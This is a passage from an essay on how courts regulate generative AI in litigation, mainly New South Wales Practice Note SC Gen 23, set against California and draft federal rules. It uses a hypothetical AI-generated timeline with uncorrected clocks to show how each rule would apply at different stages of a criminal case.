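The Supreme Court of New South Wales set its rules in Practice Note SC Gen 23, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025). The court issued a first version in November 2024 and replaced it with the current one on 28 January 2025, a few days before the rules took effect on 3 February. The District Court of New South Wales adopted the same rules from the same day in its *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024). The Local Court of New South Wales, which hears most of the state's criminal cases, followed almost a year later with *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

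Lawyers may use generative AI for "the generation of chronologies, indexes and witness lists". They may also use it to summarise documents and transcripts, and to prepare briefs or draft Crown Case Statements, in which prosecutors set out the case they intend to prove. If they use it for written submissions, they must verify that every legal citation exists and is accurate and relevant, and must check references to evidence in a similar way. They can't leave these checks to another AI tool.

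The practice note has no similar requirement for a chronology, and lawyers needn't disclose that AI made one. This gap is strange because a false date is much harder to notice than an invented case. Lawyers still have a general duty not to mislead the court, but a lawyer who believes a false date isn't misleading the court on purpose.

The rules for evidence are much stricter. Nobody may use generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit, a witness statement, or other material that a party tenders in evidence or uses in cross-examination. The ban extends to "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting" a witness's written evidence, and each affidavit or witness statement must include a statement that AI was not used in these ways. The court reasons that these documents should contain what the person knows. Hertfordshire's ADA would be hard to reconcile with that, because it put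 words that witnesses don't normally use into drafts.

Using AI for work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting a statement is still allowed. A solicitor could probably have AI summarise the phone records before interviewing a witness, then write down what the witness says. But if the summary gives the wrong time for a call and the solicitor puts that time to the witness, the witness may agree with it. The error could then end up in the statement, even though the declaration that AI didn't write it is true.

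Transcription and translation don't count as generative AI under the practice note, provided that the software doesn't otherwise generate substantive content. The exception avoids disrupting ordinary court work, but Whisper, a transcription tool, sometimes produces whole sentences that nobody said. A lawyer may well assume that the note doesn't apply to a transcript containing a threat that Whisper added.

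The court also restricts what lawyers may put into an AI tool. The restrictions cover material that is under a suppression order or was obtained by subpoena, and documents that a party had to hand over for use only in that case. A lawyer may enter this material only if satisfied that it will stay in a controlled system, that the supplier must keep it confidential, and that nobody will use it to train a model. The use must also be limited to the same proceeding, with narrow exceptions. According to the note, a chatbot may otherwise retain what a user types and reveal it to other people. JusticeText's contract with Riverside County would probably not meet these conditions, because it lets the company use transcripts to "improve" its output.

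Expert reports are the main way AI analysis reaches a court as evidence. In New South Wales, an expert generally needs the court's permission to use generative AI to prepare one, and must then say which parts involved it and name the program and version. The expert must also attach a record of how they used the tool, including any prompts, unless the court waives this requirement. That record is a better audit trail than California requires for police reports, but an ordinary prosecution chronology doesn't need one.

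### What a defendant has a right to know

American defendants have no general right to learn that police or prosecutors used AI. Federal prosecutors must let the defence inspect documents material to its case, but Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure exempts most internal documents that prosecutors and investigators make while working on the case. A timeline they make for internal use probably falls under that exemption, but the recordings it is based on do not. Under the Brady duty, prosecutors would have to disclose favourable evidence that an AI tool had found or missed, but usually not that they had used the tool.

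From 1 January 2027, a separate California law will require lawyers to disclose AI use in documents they submit to courts (Medeiros and Ross, *AI in Litigation*). It will probably cover an AI timeline that a prosecutor attaches to a motion, but not one that stays in the office or goes only to the defence during negotiations, because that isn't a court document.

The best precedent for a wider right is *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey case about facial recognition. Police used the software only to get a lead, and witnesses then picked the defendant out of a set of photographs. The state's appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the software, including its error rates, because an unreliable lead could weaken the case that the defendant was the robber. The same argument applies to a timeline that led police to a suspect, but it helps only if the defence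 already knows about the timeline, as Arteaga's lawyers knew about the search.

### One timeline at three stages

Suppose a tool produces the timeline in the doorbell case without correcting either clock, so the call appears 65 minutes before the man leaves instead of two minutes after. The table shows what each of the three rules would require, assuming the 2026 draft of Rule 707 had taken effect.

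| Use of the timeline | California, SB 524 | Federal court, draft Rule 707 | New South Wales, SC Gen 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police treat it as a lead | No notice and no duty to keep it | Does not apply | Does not apply to police work before court proceedings |
| Prosecutors show it to the defendant in plea talks | No notice and no duty to keep it, unless it is part of a covered police report | Does not apply | Lawyers may use AI without notice, but must protect restricted material; no duty to keep drafts or prompts |
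| Prosecutors put it before a jury | No extra duties at trial | Notice to the defence and proof of reliability, normally from an expert; no separate duty to keep records | Barred as evidence unless the court permits it; an expert must normally disclose and record the AI use |

Suppose police use the timeline as a lead and arrest the man. In Utah the timeline would probably need a disclaimer, but he would see it only if prosecutors gave him the document. If an officer relied on the timeline to get a search warrant, the man's lawyer could challenge the warrant under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). The lawyer would first have to make a substantial showing that the officer knowingly or recklessly included a false statement and that the warrant depended on it. An officer who honestly trusted the software probably did not act knowingly or recklessly, but one who knew that nobody had checked the clocks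 might have.

**In plea talks**, the prosecutor shows the timeline to the man's lawyer and offers a plea to manslaughter. The lawyer can dispute the timeline straight away by asking for the phone company's records and for proof that the doorbell's clock was right. But no judge has to rule on the timeline's reliability, and she has less reason to question it if she thinks an investigator made it by hand. If the man accepts the offer, a federal judge must find a factual basis for the plea. The prosecutor can usually provide one in a short summary, which could repeat the 65-minute gap.

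Federal Rule 1006 already lets a witness present a jury with a summary of records too bulky to examine in court. The other side must be able to inspect the originals, so the defence could find the UTC times in the phone company's file. Rule 707 would add a reliability hearing only if making the timeline required an expert's skill. Converting time zones and correcting clocks might require that skill, but copying timestamps into a list doesn't. A timeline from a tool that tried to correct the clocks could therefore need an expert, while one that left the time zones and clock errors uncorrected might reach the jury as an ordinary summary.

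In New South Wales, prosecutors would need either a person to build the exhibit from the records or an expert with permission to use AI. The defence could then cross-examine that person before the jury about who had checked the doorbell's clock.
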